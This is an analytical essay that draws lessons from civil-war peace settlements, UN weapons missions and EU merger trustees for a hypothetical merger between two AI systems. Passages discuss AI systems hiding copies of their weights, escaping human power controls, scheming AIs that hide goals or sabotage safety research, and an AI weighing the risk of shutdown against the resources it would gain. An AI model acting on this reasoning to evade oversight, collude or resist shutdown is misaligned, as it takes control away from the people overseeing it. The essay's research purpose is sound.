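Walter's first reply is that settlements tend to stall or collapse when promised troops don't arrive. In Chad in 1979, the factions formed a government of national unity and began withdrawing from the capital, but they carried out none of the other terms after a promised African force failed to arrive. In Uganda in 1985, Britain and Canada declined to send peacekeepers, and the combatants never implemented the agreement. These cases are suggestive, but the cause could run the other way, with governments declining to send troops because they can see that a settlement is failing.

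Her second reply is that outsiders have no obvious way to pick the cases likely to succeed. They sent troops after short and long wars, and after wars with high and low death tolls. Dwyer's findings weaken this reply. She collected data on conflicts within states from 1989 to 2014 and found that a potential guarantor is more likely to step in when it believes the combatants prefer a settlement to more fighting. That belief might rest on private conversations and intelligence, which data on war length and casualties would not capture.

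Fortna's finding that peacekeepers go to harder places seems to contradict this, but both could be true. Outsiders may stay away when combatants do not want peace and, when combatants do want it, go where it is most fragile. The two kinds of selection would then bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody can be sure which bias is larger.

If Walter's coding is right, the link between guarantees and successful settlements is unlikely to be a coincidence, even in this small sample. If guarantees had no effect and six were assigned at random among the 17 wars with talks, the chance that all six would go to the eight wars that ended in successful settlements would be about 1 in 440.

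That figure depends on how she classified individual wars, and two of her classifications are debatable. She counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a lasting success, although historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990. If that agreement is counted as a failure, guarantees succeeded in five of six cases, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 57 tries. If Nicaragua is also moved to the group without a guarantee, the record becomes four successes in five cases with a guarantee and three in 12 without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 17 tries, which makes the result fairly weak.

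Both strong guarantees were in Lebanon, and Walter concedes that massive foreign forces blur the line between a settlement the combatants reached and one an outsider imposed. These two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a larger force makes a voluntary settlement safer.

Other countries had promised a force to enforce Chad's cease-fire, yet Walter coded the war as having no guarantee. This makes sense if a guarantee means protection that arrives, but combatants have to decide whether to disarm before they know whether it will. For them, an unfulfilled promise is a failed guarantee, and a study that leaves such promises out will make guarantees look more reliable than they are. For this reason, Dwyer treats promising a guarantee and fulfilling it as separate stages.

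Later cases included the kind of failure missing from Walter's sample. The United Nations agreed to monitor and verify demobilization in Angola in 1991 and in Mozambique in 1992, after the combatants in both countries had reached comprehensive agreements. Mozambique's civil war ended, but the combatants in Angola never carried out their treaty and the war there resumed.

Walter describes guarantees as necessary but not sufficient for a settlement. Her data fit this claim poorly if it is taken literally, because two settlements held without a guarantee and no guaranteed settlement failed. Angola shows that guarantees are not sufficient, at least when the outsider only monitors. Whether they are necessary depends largely on what counts as a guarantee.

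### Does the outsider need to be able to fight?

In 1997 Walter thought that only peacekeepers backed by a promise to use force would help end a civil war, and that unarmed observers would achieve little. Peceny and Stanley disagreed in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (2001). They argue from the wars that ended in Nicaragua in 1990, El Salvador in 1992 and Guatemala in 1996 that outsiders can end a civil war without coercion by promoting liberal democracy, which changes the combatants' institutions and even how they see themselves. On this view, a side can safely disarm because its former enemy has become an opponent that competes for votes.

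Walter had already classified two of these wars differently. In her 1997 study, she classified Nicaragua as having a moderate guarantee because of the Venezuelan paratroopers, and noted that the rebels also received self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country. In 1999 she listed El Salvador among the recent agreements that included peacekeepers and brought peace. She wrote both before Peceny and Stanley published, but she could use them to answer that outsiders helped protect the settlements in Central America too.

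Guatemala is harder to fit into Dwyer's original theory. She lists it as a case where the United Nations gave a guarantee, but the UN promised only to monitor the cease-fire and to support and verify the rebels' demobilization. Dwyer calls monitoring and verification a transparency guarantee, and uses "enforcement guarantee" only for missions authorized to use force to protect the combatants from each other. In a merger, a verifier would provide the transparency guarantee. Guatemala supports the claim that combatants need an outsider if verification counts as a guarantee, but is evidence against it if only force counts.

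By 1999 Walter had changed her position. She wrote that a third party could "verify or enforce" demobilization, and that it did not need to send massive numbers of troops as long as its commitment was convincing. This view is much closer to Fortna's finding about small missions. It also makes the theory harder to disprove, since most internationally supported peace agreements include some outside monitoring.

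I think Peceny and Stanley are right that settlements can hold without a force able to defeat both sides. Their explanation, that a liberal transformation sustained the peace, is less secure. A later study summarized by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, found a cycle of social exclusion, crime and weak government in postwar Central America, rather than the self-reinforcing cycle of peace, democracy and development that this approach expects. The settlements may therefore have lasted largely for other reasons, such as exhaustion or the loss of foreign backers.

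### How much the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that carrying out a settlement has its own risks, separate from those of negotiating it, and that settlements do better when a credible outsider is present while both sides disarm. Walter's sample was too small to establish this alone, but later studies with more cases mostly support it. Outsiders probably cause some of the improvement, but how much is uncertain because peacekeepers are not assigned at random.

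The evidence does not support the claim that a guarantor must be able to overpower both sides. Sudan's settlement, which relied on an emperor's promise and careful political terms, lasted more than five years, and Fortna found that lightly armed missions often do as well as heavily armed ones. But Angola is evidence that not every outsider can serve as a guarantor.

Light monitoring may work in civil wars partly because the combatants keep some of their weapons. In Mozambique, neither side began to demobilize until UN troops arrived, and the two sides still had not disarmed when the country voted two years after the peace treaty. Walter gives the UN some of the credit for the settlement's success because it did not insist on full disarmament. An AI system that had handed over all its hardware would have no comparable means of protecting itself.

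## How have outsiders held weapons in past settlements, and what carries over to AI systems?

Walter's statistics suggest that an outside guarantor helps a settlement survive, but they provide little evidence about what the outsider should do with the weapons. The United Nations handled weapons differently in each of the four missions below, and two of them failed.

| Mission | Task | Military strength | Who controlled the weapons | Outcome |
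|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, 1991–92 | Check that the two sides monitored each other | Up to 350 unarmed observers | The two sides, while the UN counted | War resumed a month after an election |
| Mozambique, 1992–94 | Verify the cease-fire and demobilization | Up to 6,625 troops and support staff, plus 354 observers | The UN, for those it collected | Peace held for almost two decades |
| Rwanda, 1993–94 | Help carry out a peace agreement | About 2,500, cut to about 270 | The two sides | Genocide and renewed war |
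| Nepal, from 2007 | Monitor weapons and soldiers | Arms monitors but no peacekeeping troops | Each side kept the keys while the UN watched | War did not resume |

### Angola: counting without custody

Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed peace accords in May 1991, after 16 years of civil war. Soldiers from both sides were to gather at about 46 assembly areas, then go home or join a new national army. The accords left most of the monitoring to joint groups with equal numbers from each side. According to an official UN history, the UN observers' main task was to verify that these groups did their work. The observers later took over the regular counts of troops and weapons, but they were unarmed and could not have stopped anyone from taking a rifle back.

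The process was seriously behind schedule by October 1991. A year later the government had demobilized 96,620 soldiers, 80% of the number planned, while UNITA had demobilized a much smaller share of its troops. On September 27, 1992, two days before Angola voted, the two armies announced that they had disbanded.

UNITA lost the legislative election by 34% to 54%. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40% of the presidential vote. The incumbent won 50%, just short of the majority needed to avoid a second round. UNITA alleged massive fraud, but investigators found no conclusive evidence of it. Eleven former UNITA generals left the new army, UNITA forces began seizing towns, and heavy fighting broke out in the capital on October 31. The United Nations mission later abandoned 45 of its 67 locations. According to United Nations figures, the Security Council cut the mission's authorized strength to 75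 military observers in January 1993 and 50 in June.

The UN Secretary-General's list of causes for the Angolan crisis began with poor demobilization and storage of weapons and the late creation of the unified army. Africa Portal's *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023) adds that the UN mission was too small to control the process and that Namibia had received ten times as many peacekeepers in 1989. The Security Council had also planned to end the mission the day after the elections. It extended the mandate when the crisis came, but until then, a side that expected to lose could expect the UN to leave right after the vote, when it was most needed.

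### Mozambique: guards first, votes last

Mozambique's government and its rebel movement, RENAMO, signed their peace agreement in October 1992, the same month that Angola's peace agreement collapsed. When the UN Secretary-General proposed a mission to Mozambique that December, he warned the Security Council that recent experience elsewhere made the mission risky. Its authorized military strength was about 20 times that of the Angola mission.

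According to the United Nations' official history of the mission, *General Peace Agreement*, RENAMO would not send its soldiers to assembly areas until 65% of the UN troops had arrived. In merger terms, RENAMO wanted the guarantor in place before it made its first deposit. The mission had fully deployed by early May 1993, but the soldiers did not begin to assemble until November 30, and demobilization started only in March 1994. Even then RENAMO held back. By April 18 it had demobilized 561 of its soldiers, about 3%, while the government had demobilized 12,195, a fifth of its total.

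The Council had decided at the start that the two sides must complete the military steps before any election, so the vote planned for October 1993 slipped by a year. By the time it took place, more than 76,000 soldiers had left the two armies, and the UN had collected 111,539 weapons from those armies and 43,491 from paramilitary forces. The UN also moved weapons out of the soldiers' reach. According to the Secretary-General's report of July 1994, 87% of the weapons collected by then were already in regional depots (United Nations, 1994).

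This was the closest of the four missions to escrow, with the new national army in the successor's position. However, the UN's mandate was to store or destroy the weapons, not to return them if the deal failed.

On the first day of voting, RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, withdrew from the election. The UN and several African presidents pressed him to return, and he rejoined the next day. He lost by 34% to 53%, but his party won 112 of the 250 seats in parliament. RENAMO fought the government again from 2013, on a smaller scale.

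The UN had removed only some of the two sides' weapons. UNIDIR's *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes tanks and aircraft as easy to count and hard to move from their known bases, unlike small arms. It cites an estimate that 6 million AK-47 rifles were at large in the country in 1995, though its author thought this was high and had no better figure. If that estimate is even roughly right, the 155,000 weapons the UN collected amounted to less than 3% of that number. Breaking up the armies' units probably mattered more than collecting their guns.

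### Rwanda: a guarantor that left

Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement in August 1993. The United Nations (1999) inquiry into the peacekeeping mission's failure noted that the Secretary-General asked for 2,548 troops to support the agreement, but the Security Council at first authorized fewer. The mission was supposed to help keep the capital, Kigali, free of weapons under rules the two sides had agreed on. In January 1994, its commander, Roméo Dallaire, told UN headquarters that he planned to seize arms caches, and officials there told him that this went beyond his mandate.

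The genocide began in April, after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, one of the best-equipped in the force. On April 21 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 912 (1994)*, which condemned the attacks on UN personnel and cut the mission. *UN Council to reduce Rwanda peacekeepers to 270* (Leopold, 1994) reported that about 150 infantry would remain to protect Dallaire, who was to act as an intermediary and help with relief.

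Nigeria's delegate told the UN Security Council (1994) that one of its three options for Rwanda, sending a large force with authority to fight, was not feasible in the circumstances. Less than four weeks later the Council reversed itself and authorized up to 5,500 troops, according to *Massacres, 'mindless violence and carnage' rage in Rwanda* (1994). Most of them arrived after the end of the genocide, which killed about 800,000 people.

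The inquiry, whose findings are on ReliefWeb, blamed a persistent lack of political will among UN member states and a chronic lack of resources. It also found that the UN made serious mistakes with the resources it had, so more troops might not have been enough.

In the worked example, a punishment probability of 0.48 was just enough to deter B, since the minimum was 0.4375. Even a one-in-ten chance that the guarantor will withdraw when attacked is enough to make B defect, because it lowers the probability of punishment to 0.432. B can also make withdrawal more likely by attacking the guarantor first.

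### Nepal: a lock with the owner's key

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a ten-year war in 2006. The *Nepal Government, Maoist Arms Management Agreement* (2006) confined Maoist fighters and their weapons to designated camps and the army to its barracks, and both sides asked the UN to monitor them. A joint committee of the two sides, chaired by the UN, coordinated the work.

The UN supplied containers for the Maoists' weapons. Each container had a single lock, and the camp commander kept the key. A camera filmed the storage site around the clock, and UN staff watched the footage from an office in the camp, according to RAOnline, a website that carries news from Nepal. The commander could open a container whenever he liked, but not without the UN seeing it.

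The army stored an equal number of weapons in the same way. It presented about 850 on the first day, as UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace* reported, and UN teams put a barcode on each one. Storing equal numbers favors the side with the larger arsenal. If one side has 100 rifles and the other has 30, locking up 30 from each leaves the first with 70 and the second with none. Keeping the key gave the Maoists some protection against this imbalance.

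In Nepal, the UN was only a verifier. The United Nations Information Centre's *Press Statement On UNMIN's Arms Monitoring Mandate* (2009) said that the mission had no enforcement mandate or control role, and that each army's normal chain of command still applied. The statement was a response to Nepali media reports that described the UN as responsible for managing the Maoist camps.

Nepal's Maoists kept the keys to their arms containers for more than four years. ShareSansar's *Maoists agree to hand over keys to arms containers* reports that they agreed at the end of August 2011 to give the keys to monitors working for a domestic political committee. The UN mission had left that January. The committee's new head, Prime Minister Baburam Bhattarai, was a Maoist, so the former rebels gave up control of their weapons only after they had gained considerable power.

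### Why two missions worked and two did not

The settlements that succeeded did not consistently have more peacekeepers than those that failed. Peace held in Nepal without peacekeeping troops but failed in Rwanda despite about 2,500.

Angola and Mozambique make a closer comparison. Both were former Portuguese colonies, independent since 1975, whose rebels had received South African support. The mission in Mozambique was much larger and succeeded, but it may have had the easier job. UNIDIR points out that Angola had oil and diamonds to pay for a war. Mozambique's government had no comparable income, could no longer rely on its Soviet arms supplier and had already concluded that it could not afford its army, so the country's fighters had less to sustain them if they returned to war. The UN also raised money to help RENAMO become a political party, which gave its leaders something to lose if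 the fighting resumed.

A guarantor's willingness to bear losses matters most when someone tries to drive it out. In Rwanda, the killing of ten peacekeepers helped drive out the UN mission. The mission in Mozambique cost $492.6 million and had 26 deaths, according to United Nations figures, but neither army seriously tried to expel it. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the UN would have stayed if attacked.

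The most useful lesson for a merger is the order of steps. Angola held its election while UNITA still had much of its army, so the loser could reject the result and fight. In Mozambique, UN peacekeepers arrived first, then the armies demobilized, and then the country voted. In a merger, the guarantor would similarly be ready before the first deposit, and the escrow agent would release nothing early. The drawback of this order is that each side can stall, and Mozambique's timetable slipped by a year.

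Whether the parties should be able to take their weapons back is harder to settle, because that right makes a deal safer to join but also easier to leave once the results disappoint. UNITA, which had never fully disbanded its forces, went back to war after losing an election. The Maoists could have reopened their containers and did not, but they had won the most seats in Nepal's 2008 vote and led two governments before they gave up the keys. A side that is benefiting from the peace has little reason to rearm. In a merger, the right to withdraw could lapse when the second deposit arrives, before either party learns how well the successor serves it.

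None of these explanations is well established, because there are only four cases and they differ in so many ways. The order of steps has the best support, because the Secretary-General identified the problem in Angola and the UN then changed its practice in Mozambique.

### Does the outsider have to be neutral?

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that when a go-between warns one side that the other will fight, the warning is more believable if the go-between favors the side being warned than if it is neutral, though people usually want a neutral one. He compares two cases. In 1982 the United States correctly told Argentina's ruling general that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but he did not believe it. The American secretary of state sympathized with Britain, so Argentina had reason to think he would exaggerate. In 1999 a Russian envoy warned Serbia's leader to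 take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Russia was on Serbia's side and would presumably have told it if NATO was bluffing.

In Kydd's model, A holds most of a disputed resource and does not know whether B is willing to fight for more. A mediator has some information about whether B will fight. If she reports that B probably will not, A offers less, and the chance of war goes up. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has a reason to say that B will fight, whatever she believes, and A ignores her because A knows this.

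Kydd's numerical example gives a sense of how large this temptation is. A holds 60% of the resource, would have a 40% chance of winning all of it in a war, and would lose the equivalent of 30% of it by fighting. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is ready to fight for more, and the mediator's clue about this is right 60% of the time. If A believes the mediator, it offers B half of the resource when she reports that B probably won't fight, and about 58% when she reports that B probably will. When her clue is that B probably won't fight, reporting it honestly leads to war 20% of the time, while falsely reporting that B probably will fight leads to war about 3% of the time.

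A mediator who shares A's interests has a reason to be honest, because a false alarm would make A lose part of the resource for nothing. In this example, if war hurts her as much as it hurts A, she must care about A's share at least 78% as much as A does. If war hurts her only a tenth as much, about 8% is enough. But if she cared about A's share far more than A does, she would play down real threats.

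These results depend on the mediator wanting an agreement. As Kydd notes, someone with no stake in what the listener does has no reason to lie. A merger's verifier should therefore earn the same fee whether it approves or rejects the successor. The model also assumes that the mediator has learned something independently of the parties, because each will bluff to her just as it would to its opponent. The model does not cover enforcement or custody.

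Mediators may also be credible for reasons other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because a free press is more likely to expose it. Kydd's own supporting evidence is mixed. He cites a study by Christopher Gelpi in which states conceded more when an ally mediated, but he admits that many of those allies were great powers that may have used threats or rewards.

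Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators mainly want to end the war, so they tend to hurry the parties into a deal at the expense of its quality, while biased mediators take care that the terms protect the side they favor. He concludes that neutral mediators do not produce agreements with arrangements such as political or territorial power-sharing. Walter found that a guaranteed share of power helped combatants carry out a settlement, so the lack of such arrangements could be a serious weakness.

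A critic writing for E-International Relations objects that the content of an agreement is a narrow measure of a mediator's success. Svensson himself has pointed out that neutral and biased mediators may enter different conflicts. If so, some of the difference between their agreements comes from the wars themselves.

The parties can also invite outsiders who lean in opposite directions. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, argues that having mediators on both sides eases the commitment problem. In civil wars between 1989 and 2005, she found that this balance made an agreement more likely, although its effect on whether the agreement stopped the violence was less straightforward. Angola fits this pattern. The United States, which had backed UNITA, and the Soviet Union, which had backed the government, both observed the talks that produced the 1991 accords, but the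 accords failed.

For a merger, this research supports letting each system appoint its own verifier and requiring both verifiers to approve the successor's design. A neutral verifier eager for a deal might approve a doubtful design to save it, but A's own verifier would have no reason to. Bias is much more dangerous in an escrow agent, which could give the deposits to the system it favors. None of these studies tested this risk, because mediators do not usually control the parties' armies.

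### Disbanding armies and merging AI systems

**Copying.** Unlike a soldier who hands in a rifle, an AI system that deposits its weights may still have a copy. Hidden guns did not ruin the peace in Mozambique, perhaps because RENAMO's units had scattered, and to use the guns it would have had to find its fighters, persuade them to return and feed them. A hidden copy of an AI system keeps all its skills and goals together and needs only hardware to run on, so a merger is harder to secure than a demobilization. But large computing sites, like Mozambique's tanks and aircraft, are hard to hide, which is another reason to take deposits in chips.

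Mozambique's soldiers took about nine months to assemble and demobilize. AI systems might transfer money and control of computers in minutes, though moving chips or building a secure site would still take much longer. A faster transfer leaves the parties less time to betray each other, but it also leaves the guarantor less time to respond. The Security Council took almost four weeks to reverse its decision on Rwanda, and a breach between AI systems could be over before a committee could meet. Speed therefore favors a merger only if the guarantor can act automatically, under rules settled in advance.

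**Inspection.** UN observers could count UNITA's soldiers but could not examine Savimbi's intentions. An AI system could in principle let others study and test its mind, which no general can do. This could be AI systems' greatest advantage over armies, and it would also reduce the uncertainty about resolve that is central to Kydd's model. For now it is mostly a possibility, because large neural networks are still so opaque.

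**Permanence.** Demobilized armies can re-form. UNITA rebuilt its forces quickly, and RENAMO took up arms again two decades after signing a peace agreement. A shuts down in the merger and cannot regroup if the successor betrays A's goal, so A needs more certainty beforehand than RENAMO did. But if the merger succeeds and no hidden copies survive, no rival remains to restart the conflict, so the guarantor could leave for good as soon as the successor can defend itself.

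**Strength.** The UN force in Mozambique had about 6,600 troops to oversee roughly 100,000 soldiers, so it could not have defeated them by itself. But the states backing it were far stronger than either army, and both sides depended on outside money. The Security Council's members were also far stronger than the armies in Angola and Rwanda, but they lacked the will to use that strength there.

People still control the buildings, chips and electricity that today's AI systems depend on. If two future systems became more powerful than every possible outsider, even a fully determined guarantor could not punish them. It could still check the successor, or hold something that both systems needed and could not seize. This difference from past settlements is the strongest reason against relying on a guarantor, and it grows as the merging systems become more capable.

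## Could human institutions guarantee a merger between AI systems?

For now, people have more control over AI systems than any other possible third party. They control the chips, buildings and electricity the systems need, and the banks that hold any money the systems use. Developing the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it practical for governments to find the existing chips and track new ones.

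Human institutions could try to act as escrow agent, guarantor, or both. They already do limited versions of these jobs when companies merge. Courts could enforce contracts between the people who act for each AI system, and a foundation or public agency could keep a promise after the staff who made it had left.

### Trustees and escrow in company mergers

When two rival companies want to merge, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, may approve the merger only if they sell part of their business. Until the sale, the companies still control a business that will soon compete with them, and they would gain if it lost its best staff or its secrets. This is a small defection window, and the Commission relies on a monitoring trustee to watch the companies during it.

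Under the European Commission's notice on merger remedies (2008), the merging companies propose and pay a trustee, but the Commission must approve both the trustee and its contract. The Commission can give the trustee orders, while the companies need the Commission's approval to do so. The companies normally cannot merge until the trustee is in place.

The trustee makes sure that the companies run the business separately and keep it in good condition. It supervises the division of any shared staff and equipment, and checks that the buyer is suitable and that the transfer happens. It handles questions from outsiders and reports to the Commission. It can inspect the companies' books and remove the manager who runs the business during this period. In some cases it votes the companies' shares in that business.

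The companies usually have about six months to agree on a sale. If they fail, a divestiture trustee gets about three months to sell the business at whatever price it can get, and the companies cannot revoke the trustee's power to sell. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes the same sequence as current practice. Sometimes the companies must instead agree in advance to sell a more attractive business if they miss the deadline. Both rules penalize stalling without anyone having to prove bad faith. The parties to an AI merger could, for example, agree that a party that misses its deadline forfeits part of its deposit.

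In a company sale, the buyer and seller often appoint an escrow agent to hold part of the price. If the seller's statements about the company prove false, the buyer can claim some of that money. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) found that the median amount held for such claims had risen to 10% of the price in deals without insurance against false statements. According to SRS Acquiom's *July 2026 M&A Insights Newsletter* (2026), the median period for making claims is 15 months in deals of up to $50 million.

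| Outsider | Who appoints it | Its job | When the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring trustee | The companies, with the Commission's approval | Guard the business until its sale | The Commission discharges it after the transfer |
| Divestiture trustee | The companies, with the Commission's approval | Sell the business if the companies have not | The sale closes |
| Escrow agent | Buyer and seller | Hold part of the price | The period for claims ends, except for sums still in dispute |

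A 10% deposit is enough for companies because courts can enforce the rest of the deal. It would do little to prevent defection between AI systems that no court could control. In the worked example, B gets 90 units by defecting and 55 by completing the merger, so its deposit would have to be at least 35 of its own 50 units to remove the gain from defecting. A 10% deposit would be only 5 units.

It is harder to say how well trustees work. *Fixing the fix?* (Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter, 2025) summarizes a Commission study of 20 years of EU antitrust remedies, which deal with anticompetitive conduct rather than mergers. Companies carried out most of the remedies, but fewer than half had the intended effect. Promises to behave differently were often ineffective, and the study recommends appointing monitoring trustees as standard practice. These findings suggest that a completed transfer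 is more reliable than a promise of good conduct, which also favors escrow over a guarantee, but they do not show how often merger trustees succeed.

A monitoring trustee also serves different parties than a merger guarantor does. It protects customers and competitors from the merging companies, which need little protection from each other because both remain subject to the law. The Commission can fine either company if it breaks its commitments.

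### Can people check a successor they do not understand?

A monitoring trustee works with accounts, contracts and staff lists, and the European Commission considers auditing firms well suited to the job. Nobody yet knows how to audit an AI system's goals in the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

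Developers already have this problem with systems they trained themselves. A human verifier would have to examine a successor that two AI systems had designed and that might be more capable than either of them.

People could still do the parts of the job that don't require understanding the successor. They could count chips, guard the building site and confirm that the machine runs exactly the program both parties approved. The parties' own verifiers would judge the program, and the human escrow agent would wait for both parties to approve it.

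This could protect A and B from each other but would not protect anyone else. A and B could both approve a successor that serves them well and harms people, and the human institution would have no independent way of knowing.

### Can people act in time?

The EU timetable allows about a year from the Commission's decision to the completed sale, and the companies normally have two weeks just to propose a monitoring trustee. AI systems could transfer money and passwords in minutes.

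*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organizations interact, including oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. It distinguishes three settings, in which organizations have progressively less control: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A merger between rival companies' systems would belong to the second setting if the companies had agreed on rules for it, and to the third if the systems had arranged it themselves.

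But a guarantor doesn't always have to act as fast as the cheat. If B seizes A's chips in a few minutes and people still control the electricity, they can punish B hours later by cutting the power. They have to do this before B stops depending on them, for instance by copying itself to computers they don't know about. In the worked example, a 43.75% chance of punishment was enough to deter B, and a slow institution could provide that chance if B couldn't escape its control before it acted.

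Secure escrow also gives people more time, because the agent can spend days on each check while neither party can reach the deposits. The response to an attack on the escrow site would still have to be automatic, so A and B would have to trust the software as well as the people.

### Would an AI system believe a human promise?

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider a simpler deal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. They propose paying early schemers to reveal their goals or stop sabotaging safety research, while such systems would have little chance of seizing power themselves. Schemers are AI systems that strategically hide goals their developers never intended them to have.

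People's difficulty in making believable promises has been called the central bottleneck in deals with AIs. The AI helps first and gets most of its payment later, when people may have little reason left to pay, and it cannot sue them because it is not a legal person. People can offer more to make up for the doubt, but an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick.

A human escrow agent would face the same distrust and be less able to compensate for it with a better offer. The gain comes from the merger, so the agent can raise the offer only by adding its own resources. In the worked example, A had to be at least 70% sure that the agent was honest.

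*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a reply to that proposal, sorts the doubts an AI system might have into three kinds. The AI may doubt that the offer is real, fear that people will take back what they give it, or expect them to break their word for the same reasons they break promises to each other.

An AI system could reasonably doubt that an institution's offer to supervise a merger with a rival was real. Developers test AI systems in invented situations, and a developer might invent such an offer to find out whether its system would collude with another. Developers can also train AI systems to believe false things. The *Taxonomy* describes research in which training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents made it believe plausible falsehoods fairly reliably, and larger models seemed no more resistant.

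One remedy is for the AI to judge the evidence itself. A system that does AI research for its developer needs accurate beliefs about the field to be useful, so it might be able to tell how hard a piece of evidence would be to fake. People could also let it run experiments, such as trying to plant false beliefs in a copy of itself, though the *Taxonomy* concedes that people could falsify those experiments too. *Agenda* suggests that developers publicly promise never to use a fake negotiation as a trap, and keep that promise long enough for it to become believable. They would then lose a way of catching dangerous systems.

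The second doubt, about losing its property, is harder to remove in a merger. The *Taxonomy* points out that people have less reason to defend an AI's property than a neighbor's, since they can let the AI lose its assets without expecting to lose their own. Its preferred remedy is to pay the AI quickly, in a form that the AI can verify and people cannot take back. In escrow, the AI instead hands over its assets and has to trust people to return them or pass them on. Handing them over in portions would help, if the assets can be divided.

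The third doubt is that people will break their word, as they do with each other. This doubt is most serious when a deal involves very powerful parties or a lot of money, because either can make cheating very tempting, and a merger could involve both.

The *Taxonomy* treats authority as a separate obstacle, because the human negotiators may have no right to offer what the AI wants. A company cannot bind its government, and a government cannot fully bind its successors. One reader of the *Taxonomy* objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their countries, let alone for humanity. Its author largely agreed, and would welcome governments negotiating in the companies' place if they took the risks from AI seriously.

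Several proposals try to get around the AI's lack of legal rights. Stastny and his coauthors suggest a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than its developer. They admit that binding the trustees legally might be difficult. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* uses a kind of contract that courts already enforce, made between the developer and a person the AI trusts. That person can sue if the developer breaks its word. The AI has to trust the person and the courts' treatment of human contracts, but it doesn't have to trust the developer or need a court to recognize its own rights.

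To merge, AI systems A and B could each choose a human representative, and the two representatives could sign a contract with a human escrow company. This seems the most practical of the proposals because it needs no new law. It would fail if a representative betrayed the system they represented, or if the courts lost the power to enforce the contract, which is a real possibility once AI systems are strong enough to threaten governments.

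A good record would make all of these promises more believable. Redwood's proposal includes small deals with immediate payment when an AI can show at once that its behavior has improved. But *Agenda* notes that a good reputation keeps people honest only while it is worth more to them than the gain from cheating, and that organizations have a poor record of keeping promises when the stakes are high. A merger puts everything both systems own into one transaction, so a record of small deals might add little credibility.

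The *Taxonomy* is more optimistic than Redwood about human credibility, but mainly because it favors deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. It therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI would trust people with all its assets and then shut down.

### Why people might refuse

People would not be neutral in a merger between AI systems, because the successor would be stronger than either original and people could no longer use one system to watch the other. Developers already consider having AI systems monitor each other for sabotage, but a monitor is useless if it shares the goals of the system it watches.

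Merger control lets regulators block a merger to protect outsiders, and people could reasonably claim the same right over mergers between AI systems. They might also demand conditions, such as a share of the successor's goals. In the worked example, A and B together gain 30 units more from merging than from conflict. If the merger would harm people by more than 30 units, A and B could not fully compensate them and still be better off than in conflict.

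If an institution refuses to guarantee a merger and the two systems, A and B, then go to war, the war could do people great harm. But an institution strong enough to protect a merger might also be strong enough to keep the peace without one. It could guarantee a division of resources between A and B and leave each able to check the other. People would usually have good reason to prefer this to a merger, even if it left A and B slightly worse off.

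One argument for helping AI systems merge is that they would have a reason to preserve human courts if they could merge only with those courts' help. The economist Robin Hanson similarly hoped that AI systems would respect people's property if they used the same law among themselves as with people, and Dai's warning about law in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* was a reply to him. But the reason to preserve the courts would probably disappear once the successor was running, and people would then lose their leverage.

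An AI is corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai doubts that a corrigible AI could merge with one that people cannot shut down. If the corrigible AI's commitment covers any successor it helps to build, people must be able to shut down the merged system too, so the other AI would have to give up its independence to join. Dai also doubts that two AIs could merge if they are corrigible in different ways.

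Dai's conclusion may be too strong if B cares only about its expected resources. Suppose B would get 40 units from conflict and 55 from a merger, but nothing if people shut the successor down. B should still merge if the risk of shutdown is below about 27%. The harder problem is that permission to shut a system down is harder to divide than resources, which A and B can split 60–40, because a successor that obeyed only 60% of shutdown orders would not be under human control.

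If both systems are corrigible but answer to different companies, the companies could agree on who may shut down the successor. The deal would then effectively be between the companies, and a court could enforce it. Human institutions are best suited to guaranteeing mergers like this, in which neither AI system can resist its owner, and least suited to guaranteeing mergers between independent systems, which would need a guarantor more.

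### Where institutions stand

No human institution guarantees deals between AI systems. The closest recent commitments and proposals all concern the companies and governments that develop these systems.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged the same. These evaluators could gain experience that a merger's verifier would need, but the pledges concern the companies' own development of AI.

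On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it would be a weak basis for a guarantee even if it covered mergers.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose something closer to a merger, but between laboratories. They argue that whichever country is losing a race for powerful AI has a reason to attack before the other wins. Sharing a finished model costs almost nothing, but if the two countries only promised to share their best ones, either could secretly keep a better model and share a worse one.

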